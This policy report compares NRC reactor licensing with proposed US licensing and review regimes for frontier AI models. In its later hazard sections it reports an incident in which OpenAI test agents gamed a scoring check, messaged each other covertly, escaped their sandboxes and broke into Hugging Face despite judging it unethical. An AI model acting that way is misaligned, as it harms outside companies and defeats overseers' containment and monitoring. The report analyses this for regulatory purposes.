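# Nuclear power regulation as a model or a warning for licensing frontier AI

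## How reactors are licensed and what a frontier AI model is

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that decides whether a company may build and run a civilian nuclear reactor. Some lawmakers, scholars and heads of AI companies want a similar agency for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A developer would need the government's permission to train such a model or to put it to use. Opponents argue that the NRC stifled nuclear power in the United States and that a similar agency would stifle AI.

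This report compares AI with nuclear power plants, but most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas. Three are the early years of fission and the bomb, strategy between rival powers, and international bodies and treaties. The fourth, which Hatz describes as relatively new, is safety regulation within one country. She doesn't give the number of works in each area, so "mostly about weapons" is an inference from her categories, though her abstract supports it by presenting the analogy as one between AI and nuclear weapons. Lessons about arms races are of little help in deciding whether a domestic agency can judge the safety of a commercial product.

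### Why Congress created the NRC

Until 1954 nuclear technology in the United States was close to a government monopoly, under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). That year Congress opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC two jobs. According to the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, the AEC had to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and write rules to protect the public from radiation.

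The two jobs conflicted within a couple of years, over a sodium-cooled reactor called Fermi 1, about 30 miles outside Detroit. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, recount that the AEC's chair told Congress in 1956 that he had already promised to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet finished the review that would decide whether to allow it. An AEC advisory committee of outside experts had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC granted the permit anyway. Years later, after the plant reached full power, a problem in the sodium circulation melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

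By 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by half, and the average wait for a construction permit had risen from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months. The AEC satisfied neither the utilities, which wanted faster decisions, nor its critics, who wanted stricter ones. Critics also had fair reason to doubt any decision in a reactor's favor, because the AEC was responsible for promoting the industry's growth as well as regulating it.

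In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress dissolved the AEC and split its duties. A new Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, took over the promotion of nuclear power, and the NRC took over safety. The NRC's first commissioners took office on January 19, 1975, and four of the five had AEC experience (Geiger, 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, Longstreth and colleagues report, a presidential commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key NRC offices.

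### One reactor's path through the NRC

Kemmerer Unit 1, in Wyoming, is a recent case that shows each step. The developer, TerraPower, chose the older of two routes, in which a company first gets a permit to build and later a license to operate. It held long discussions with NRC staff before formally applying, and sent them technical reports on parts of the design. It submitted the application on March 28, 2024, and the document was 14,000 pages long, according to the chief executive in POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*. The main part was a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the proposed design and site and analyzes hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or make them less severe.

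NRC staff first checked that the application was complete enough to review, and accepted it on May 21, 2024, according to the *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025). They then reviewed safety and environmental effects in parallel. Staff compared the design with the regulations, audited the company's supporting work and asked for clarifications. They also granted four exemptions from existing rules, including ones on the reactor's unusual fuel and the analysis of its emergency cooling. They finished in November 2025, nine months ahead of their first estimate.

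The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts whose doubts about Fermi 1 the AEC had disregarded, reviewed the design next and concentrated on what was new in it. In a letter of November 16, 2025, the committee supported the permit and listed matters that would need closer attention before the plant could operate, including sodium fires and proof that the passive cooling works.

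The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every power reactor's construction permit, even when nobody objects. The NRC invited petitions to intervene in the Kemmerer case in June 2024 and received none, so the five commissioners held the hearing themselves and put nine written questions to the staff and the company. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* of March 4, 2026, they asked whether the record was adequate and whether the staff's findings were reasonably supported "in logic and fact", rather than repeating the technical review. If opponents had intervened, a licensing board of administrative judges would have heard the dispute, with appeals to the commissioners and then to a federal court. Such contests have often taken years. A rule of October 2026, described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026),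 sets timetables for them without changing the safety standards.

The staff issued the permit on March 9, and construction had begun by late April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The commissioners found "reasonable assurance" that the company would settle the open safety questions by the time it finished building, but they stated that the permit does not approve the design. One of the largest uncertainties is whether hot sodium could react with the molten salt that carries heat to the generators. The company still has research to do on the equipment that keeps the two apart, and it must report on that research every year.

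TerraPower expects to finish by February 2031. It needs an operating license before it can load fuel, and to get one it must submit a final safety analysis report on the plant as built. The staff and the advisory committee will review the project again, but this time there will be a hearing only if someone with an interest in the matter asks for one. The eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* requires the commissioners to find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit and can run it without endangering public health and safety.

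This two-step route lets a company start building before the design is final, so the NRC may require expensive changes to a reactor that is nearly complete. In 1989 the agency added a second route, the combined license, which authorizes construction and operation together. The license lists in advance the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must pass, and the company may load fuel once the NRC has confirmed the results. A reactor vendor can also have a standard design certified once, for use at many sites. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023), every plant then operating or under construction had been licensed by the two-step route except Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. A drawback of the combined license is that it tends to fix a design early. At Vogtle the builders found during construction that they needed significant design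 changes, which contributed to the project's long delays and overruns.

### Adequate protection and the burden of proof

The legal test behind all these steps is "adequate protection". An early test case arose when labor unions challenged the construction permit for Fermi 1. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that, at the construction stage, the AEC needed only to find reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could be built and operated at the site. But before the reactor could run, the AEC would have to make a positive finding that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public".

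Congress never defined "adequate protection," as a federal appeals court noted in 2009 in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, which relied on the D.C. Circuit's *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1968). The NRC's regulations instead require "reasonable assurance" that a plant will not endanger the public, and in practice the two phrases work as one test. Neither phrase means zero risk or sets a numerical limit, and the agency must decide how much protection is adequate.

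A company that wants a license must show that its reactor is safe enough. The NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on the applicant, or on whoever proposes an order, unless the presiding officer rules otherwise. NRC staff who want to impose an order on an existing plant must therefore justify it. When Oklo, a developer of very small reactors, applied for a combined license, the NRC ended its review without deciding whether the design was safe. According to the National Academies, it did so because Oklo had not adequately answered requests for information. Oklo could apply again, but it was left without a license. Meeting the burden is also expensive, because the tests, analyses and documents for an application can cost many hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of tens of millions in NRC fees.

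### How developers make and use a frontier model

Unlike a frontier model, a reactor is described in detail on paper before anyone builds it. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on numbers called weights, commonly hundreds of billions of them or more. At the start the weights are random, so the output is gibberish.

In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). If the network gave probability p to the word that came next, the program scores the error as −log p, which is nearly zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p falls toward 0. The program then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error and shifts all the weights slightly to lower it. Developers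 repeat this over trillions of words, on many thousands of specialized chips, for weeks or months.

In a second stage, developers make the text predictor useful by training it further on sample answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. Engineers do not write the model's abilities into it line by line, and developers find out much of what it can do by testing it once it exists, which is called evaluation.

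Training a model produces a file containing its weights. Even a very large model's weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which cannot be recalled once published. Work that Hatz cites on controlling AI through computer chips concedes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

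Altering a model costs far less than making one. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. A hospital might do this to help the model handle its records better, and someone else might do it to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Written instructions supplied with each user's question can also change how a model behaves, without changing the weights.

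By itself, a model only converts text, images or sound into other text, images or sound. Developers make it an agent by connecting it to tools through a program that carries out the actions its output calls for. To fix a software bug, for example, the model produces a command to run the software's tests. The program runs the command and returns the error message to the model, which then produces a change to the code. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or someone stops it. With access to a web browser, an email account and a means of payment, the same weights can be used for tasks that would be impossible in a chat window.

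Deployment means putting a model to use. It often begins inside the company, where staff may use a model well before the public can. Outside customers usually reach the model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers the company controls. This lets the company watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. A company that publishes the weights loses those controls over the copies other people download.

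The word "frontier" commonly refers to an AI model's rank among its contemporaries. Hatz, following earlier work on regulation, uses it for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. This second definition is harder to administer, because someone must test a model for danger before anyone knows whether the rules apply, whereas an official can estimate a model's rank from its size or test scores.

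### What counts as licensing

A license is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it can legally begin an activity. If the NRC had never decided on TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor, the company could not have built it. Other arrangements also bring companies into contact with a regulator, but they don't prohibit the activity by default.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Example |
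|---|---|---|
| Registration | A person or company gives the authority its details and may then proceed | US owners of drones heavier than 250 grams register with the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Disclosure | A company publishes or files set information, and no official approves the product | Nutrition labels on packaged food |
| Certification | A qualified body confirms that a product meets a stated standard | The NRC certifies a standard reactor design, but a company still needs a license to build one |
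| Voluntary review | A company lets outsiders examine its product without any legal duty to do so | In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release |
| Power to order withdrawal | A company sells first, and the authority may later make it take the product back | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of defective cars, which need no federal approval before sale |

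An order to withdraw a product can hurt a company as badly as the refusal of a license. But a car stays on the road while officials decide whether to order a recall, whereas a reactor can't be built while officials decide whether to license it. The highway agency must also show that a car is defective, while a reactor company must show that its reactor is safe. The NRC can both license plants and order changes at plants that already have a license, so a proposal for "an NRC for AI" could mean either power or both.

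## What an NRC for AI would have power to do

Proposals for "an NRC for AI" differ most in what happens when the agency does nothing. TerraPower needed the NRC's approval before it could build its reactor. Only a few AI proposals would make the developer wait. Under most of the AI bills that members of Congress introduced or outlined in 2026, a developer could release a model without waiting, and an official who wanted to stop the release would have to justify the order.

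### Permission before training or release

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped put licensing on the political agenda in May 2023, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license the development and release of AI models above a certain scale and could revoke the licenses of companies that failed to meet safety standards. He told the senators that computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a license, but that he would prefer to use a list of dangerous abilities. He also wanted independent auditors to check compliance.

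The two senators who led that subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation in September 2023. It proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents. These conditions concern how a company works, and the framework set no safety standard that a particular model had to meet.

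*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. These resemble the NRC's operating license and construction permit, but a development license would be harder to administer than a construction permit. TerraPower could describe its reactor to the NRC in detail before building it. An AI developer can describe its training plan, security and past conduct, but it can't predict with much confidence what the finished model will be able to do. The argument for a development license is that a model can cause harm before release, because staff use it and thieves may copy its weights. The paper presents licensing as one option, alongside giving regulators the power to enforce standards, and argues that self-regulation would not be enough.

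Politicians then lost interest for a while. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's public support for licensing in 2023 with the federal government's later opposition to even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) is the closest thing to a licensing bill before Congress in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on September 3, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models.

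Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a permit system would follow the pause. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would authorize companies to work on advanced AI, and its secretary would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology improved. Companies would have to give the department full access to their data centers and computer systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Sanders and Casar themselves write of model reviews rather than permits, and they let the agency decide what a developer must show. Under either system, development would remain stopped if the agency were slow or unfunded, whereas under most other bills it would continue.

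The ban may also cover more than its name suggests. The sponsors define superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many researchers would call that artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep "superintelligence" for something well beyond it. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, the bill would arguably prohibit a model that is already on sale, and the new agency would supervise its destruction.

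*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) starts from the NRC as a precedent. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, wants a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require reports, write rules that take account of costs and benefits, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He has not decided whether it should also issue licenses, the NRC's central power. He writes that it "might have licensing authority" and adds, "This is not clear." He calls all his notes preliminary.

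### Review before release

Officials can also examine models before release without making developers wait for approval. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to US users, if they are general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Before deploying one, the developer would have to run a test designed by a new Commerce Department office and submit the results with a written notice.

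The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. The official in charge could prohibit deployment after finding that the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could face ten years in prison.

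The bill creates a veto rather than a license. A developer must run the test and give notice, but it needs no approval, and it may release the model if the office never opens a review. The text does not expressly forbid release even during a review, though the Secretary could write rules on timing. The veto covers only deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company's own staff could keep using a model that the government had judged too dangerous to release.

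Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, also drops the veto. Developers of advanced AI would have to join an Energy Department testing program, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. Once a developer had cooperated, it could deploy the model whatever the tests found. The U.S. Senate text defers the question of a permanent regulator by requiring the department to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days.

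A deadline can weaken a mandatory test further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every frontier model on time.

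When the AEC's caseload outgrew its staff in the late 1960s, reactor companies had to wait longer for construction permits. If applications had been approved by default after a deadline, the same staff shortage would have let reactors go ahead without a full review instead of delaying them. Companies facing delays have a reason to lobby for a larger agency budget. Under default approval, underfunding hurts the public instead, which is less likely to notice.

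The White House's review is voluntary. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a federal framework for access to certain advanced models before release, as Mondaq reported. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan describe a 30-day review period in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computers, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order also expressly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

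Mills also reports that in the same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. If that account is accurate, the administration has already used one kind of license on AI models. An export license controls who abroad may receive a model, but not whether a company may train it or sell it at home.

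### Power to stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced in July, would let a developer proceed until the government finds an emergency. Like S. 5616, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise that figure but not lower it. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time of release. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an annual audit.

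The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill would require the verifier, not the developer, to have a license. To get one, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate, and it could lose the license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could not delay a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

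According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or use inside the company after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This power is broader than what S. 5616 provides, but the threshold is high. The bill calls a risk catastrophic only if it is material and foreseeable and the harm would be very large, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

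The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Without one, whatever the order had blocked would be allowed again. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* sums up the bill's approach: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events."

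A draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026, would have made the government's task even harder. Evaluators would have needed no license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model first and defend the decision afterward, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would apparently have stayed in use while the government argued its case.

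Two other bipartisan proposals rely on emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The SAFE AI Act existed only as an outline in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release. Her reasoning resembles the case for licensing, but the announcement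 doesn't mention requiring companies to wait for approval.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides, and when | Who must show what | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reactor license | A plan to build or run a power reactor | The NRC, before construction and before operation | The company, that the reactor is safe enough | The company must wait |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Work on AI that a new department defines as advanced | The department, before development | The department would set the test | The developer must wait |
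| S. 5616 (2024) | A plan to release a covered model above 10^26 operations | A Commerce Department official, around the time of release | The developer supplies test results; the official must find unmitigated risk | The developer may release |
| S. 2938 (2025) | A plan to deploy an advanced AI system | Nobody approves; the Energy Department tests | The developer, that it has cooperated | A developer that has cooperated may release |
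| Order of June 2, 2026 | The developer's choice to submit a model | Nobody approves; federal agencies review before release | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (2026) | An imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 operations | The Secretary of Commerce, at any stage | The Secretary, that the risk exists | The developer may proceed, and earlier orders lapse |
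| Anthropic's leaked draft (2026) | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, when the government asks | The government, that the risk exists | The developer may proceed |
| SAFE AI Act outline (2026) | A serious and immediate danger | The federal government, once the danger appears | The outline's announcement does not specify | The developer may proceed |

Some people would borrow a good deal from nuclear regulation without requiring a license. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and would place federal examiners inside AI companies, partly following the practice at nuclear power plants. Examiners would check the safeguards while a model was being built, but the company wouldn't need their approval to move to the next step. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)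 and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, because they considered the companies' voluntary commitments too weak. They called these measures a minimum and did not include a license among them.

### The case for a license, in five premises

A license costs more than most of these measures, because it holds up safe models along with dangerous ones. The case for one therefore has to establish more. It rests on five premises:

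1. One failure could harm very many outsiders, meaning people who neither built the model nor chose to use it. If only customers were at risk, they could decide for themselves whether to accept the danger.
2. The harm could not be undone or paid for. If it could, courts might make the company pay afterward, and the prospect of a large bill would make it careful.
3. An examiner can tell beforehand whether a system is safe enough. Otherwise the agency will approve dangerous models, refuse safe ones, or do both.
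4. Permission would cover the routes by which harm arises. A license to sell a model doesn't touch harm from a company's internal use of it, from stolen weights or from a model made in another country.
5. The cost of delay is smaller than the harm averted. That cost includes the medical research, security fixes and other benefits that people would have had sooner.

A rough calculation shows how the premises depend on one another. Let p be the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe if nobody reviews it, and H the size of the harm. Let c be the share of that danger from routes the license covers, and d the share of the covered danger that examiners would detect and prevent. The license averts an expected harm of p × H × c × d, and it is worth having if that exceeds D, the burden of the review, including the delay.

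Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the license covers half of the danger and examiners prevent half of what it covers, the license averts $250 million of expected harm. A review that costs $100 million would be worthwhile, and one that costs $400 million would not. If the license covers none of the danger, or examiners prevent none of what it covers, the license averts nothing, however large the potential damage. Someone who argues only that AI could be as dangerous as a reactor has supported the premises about the probability and size of the damage, but not those about what the license covers, what examiners can prevent, and what the review costs.

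The burden of proof matters most when examiners can't tell whether a model is safe. If the developer must prove safety, uncertainty keeps the model off the market, much as unanswered questions left Oklo without a reactor license. The uncertainty may be much greater in AI, so a strict licensing requirement could amount to a ban. If the government must prove danger, as under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can release the model despite the uncertainty.

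The weaker measures avoid some of these premises. The veto in S. 5616 still depends on all five, but the examiner has an easier job, which is to spot particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, rather than to find a model safe overall. The bill's 90-day limit on reviews also limits the harm from delay. But the veto covers only release outside the company. Sara Jacobs's office quotes her complaint that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and a veto on release would not stop a model from doing this during testing.

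Mandatory tests without a veto, like those in S. 2938, do not depend on the premise that an examiner can tell beforehand whether a model is safe enough (premise 3). A test can be useful to the developer and to Congress even if it doesn't settle that question, and a mistaken result cannot keep a safe model off the market. Delay also matters less (premise 5), since a developer does not need a favorable result to release its model. The voluntary review in the June order also avoids premise 4, because it does not claim to cover every route to harm. Companies unwilling to accept the delay can stay out, but their models may be the ones that most need review.

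The case for published risk plans and reports depends on even fewer premises. It does not need premises 2, 3 or 5, because the documents are useful whether or not the harm could be undone, require no prior verdict on safety, and cause little delay. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are a partial exception, because they would have to judge whether a developer had done enough. That depends on premise 3, though release would not wait for their judgment.

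Emergency powers don't require a regulator to judge models before release (premise 3), and because they affect only models that have raised concern, they avoid most of the burden of delay (premise 5). They work only if someone notices the danger in time and the regulator's order has an effect. An order could work well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little about open weights that thousands of people had already downloaded, or about an attack that was over within hours. Harm is hardest to undo in those last two cases, so premise 2, which helps justify government action, is also a reason not to wait for an emergency.

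A permanent ban on superintelligence avoids the need for premise 3 in another way, because nobody has to judge whether a superintelligent system is safe, although someone must still recognize one. But a ban requires a much stronger version of premise 5, because people would give up the benefits of such a system for good instead of waiting longer for them.

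## How the hazards of reactors and AI models differ

The case for licensing starts with two premises about harm. A single failure could hurt a great many third parties (premise 1), and nobody could undo the damage or pay for it (premise 2). Few people doubt either premise for reactors, but both are disputed for AI.

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. IEEE's *Hazard* attributes this distinction to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. The NRC's *Risk* defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be.

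The main hazard in a reactor is the radioactive material in its fuel. Engineers know where the material is and can calculate how much there is, and that amount is the most that could escape. Good maintenance reduces the risk of a release but doesn't change the hazard. A model's weights become hazardous only when somebody runs them. The hazard then depends on what the model can do, what it is connected to and what its user wants, and no fixed quantity of material limits the harm.

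### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

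OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found that a service they all used to install software could also carry messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

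METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. The effort was pointless because the check they were trying to fool wasn't in OpenAI's version of the test.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Fortune (2026) named Modal Labs as a second company, although METR found that the agents had entered one customer's application there and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. METR's figures are estimates. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. The investigators had so much text to read that they gave most of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

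About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Requiring a license to release models would therefore not have helped, because there was no release of the research model to approve, and an examiner reviewing the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen it with its filters on.

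The NRC can wait until just before a reactor operates to make its strictest finding, because a reactor without fuel can't irradiate anyone. An AI model can cause harm as soon as training has made it capable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI's risks arise during development as well as after adoption. A license could have had an effect in July only if it covered development, or at least set conditions on how OpenAI ran its tests.

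### What an examiner can know in advance

Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior before anyone builds it. For example, fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because fission products continue to decay. *Calculation of Decay Heat*, part of a training text for nuclear workers, describes how to calculate this heat from the fuel's history. A designer can therefore size the cooling system years in advance, and an NRC reviewer can check the calculations.

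No such calculation can predict a model's behavior from its training plan. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell argue in *When code isn't law* (2025) that nobody can directly analyze or specify a deep-learning system, or audit it against regulations, because its behavior emerges from training instead of deliberate design. The July incident is an example. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run that contributed to the research model had increasingly probed for hidden files and passed data to one another through unauthorized channels. OpenAI believes the secret communication grew out of training meant to help agents cooperate on shared tasks. It measured the trend only afterward, using monitoring tools it had improved with hindsight.

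An applicant for a license to train a model therefore couldn't supply anything like TerraPower's preliminary safety analysis. The NRC did let TerraPower start building while a question about hot sodium and molten salt was still open, but the NRC could identify that question and require research on it. An AI examiner may not know which questions to ask.

Judge and colleagues still recommend licensing, together with disclosure of training data and the capacity to intervene quickly, while researchers look for kinds of AI that can be proved safe. An opponent could conclude from the same facts that a licensing decision would be guesswork.

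### Location and barriers

A reactor stays where it was built. The NRC reviews the site along with the design, and its inspectors always know where the reactor is. Copies of a model, by contrast, can run in any data center with enough suitable chips.

Reactors also need uranium, which governments can keep from people who shouldn't have it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but the essay cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China and notes that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. According to work that Hatz reviews, chips are also harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. A license for a model can bind a company wherever its computers are, but it can't bind a stranger who obtains the file.

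The barriers differ as well. Layers of metal and concrete surround a reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* describes the access hatch of a containment building as an airtight door system that keeps the structure able to hold pressure. OpenAI's barriers in July were software. The agents needed to install programs, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that could reach the internet, and the agents exploited that service to get out.

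Capable AI agents search for weaknesses in their containment, unlike steam in a reactor building, so a sandbox strong enough for one model may fail with the next. A licensing agency would have to test the sandbox against the particular model it was supposed to hold, and repeat the test for each more capable one. Distance also offers no protection from an AI model. Emergency planners can work out who lives near a reactor, but nobody could have identified in advance the companies exposed to OpenAI's test.

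### Measuring the harm

Radioactivity has standard units, the curie and the becquerel, and so does the dose a person receives. The NRC can ask an applicant to calculate the dose that someone at the edge of the site would receive in an accident, and can then challenge the result. These figures help the agency decide whether a design provides adequate protection.

AI could cause a bank failure, an epidemic or a wave of blackmail, and no single unit measures all of these harms. OECD's *Name it to tame it* points out that financial losses and the number of people affected may be countable, while psychological and reputational harms are harder to quantify. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which harms matter and set a separate limit for each, as the FRONTIER Act does for casualties and property damage. A model that passes a test for every harm lawmakers chose could still cause one that nobody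 had listed.

### Misuse and shared flaws

Reactor regulation is mostly about accidents. Operators must also guard against sabotage, but their customers receive only electricity and can't use the reactor as a weapon. With AI, the danger may come from the customers. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) places the harm after a model's release, when people use it maliciously on a large scale.

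Misuse is harder to analyze than mechanical failure. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick, and strengthening the pump next to it won't make it stick more often. But an attacker targets the weakest safeguard and tries again after failing. A license meant to prevent misuse would need conditions on who may use a model and how the developer monitors them. A good record with ordinary users would be poor evidence that those conditions were working.

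No person directed the Hugging Face attack, so it was not misuse. It was also not an accident in the usual sense, because METR found that the agents took part even though their written reasoning identified the attack as unethical and outside their task. Rules designed only for equipment failures and criminal customers would not cover this kind of harm.

Every copy of a model also has the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses, whereas US reactors differ enough that a defect in one may be absent from another. METR's investigation offers some evidence of a shared weakness. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. A shared weakness may not fully explain this, because the agents were reading one another's messages, and OpenAI found that the messages influenced what they did.

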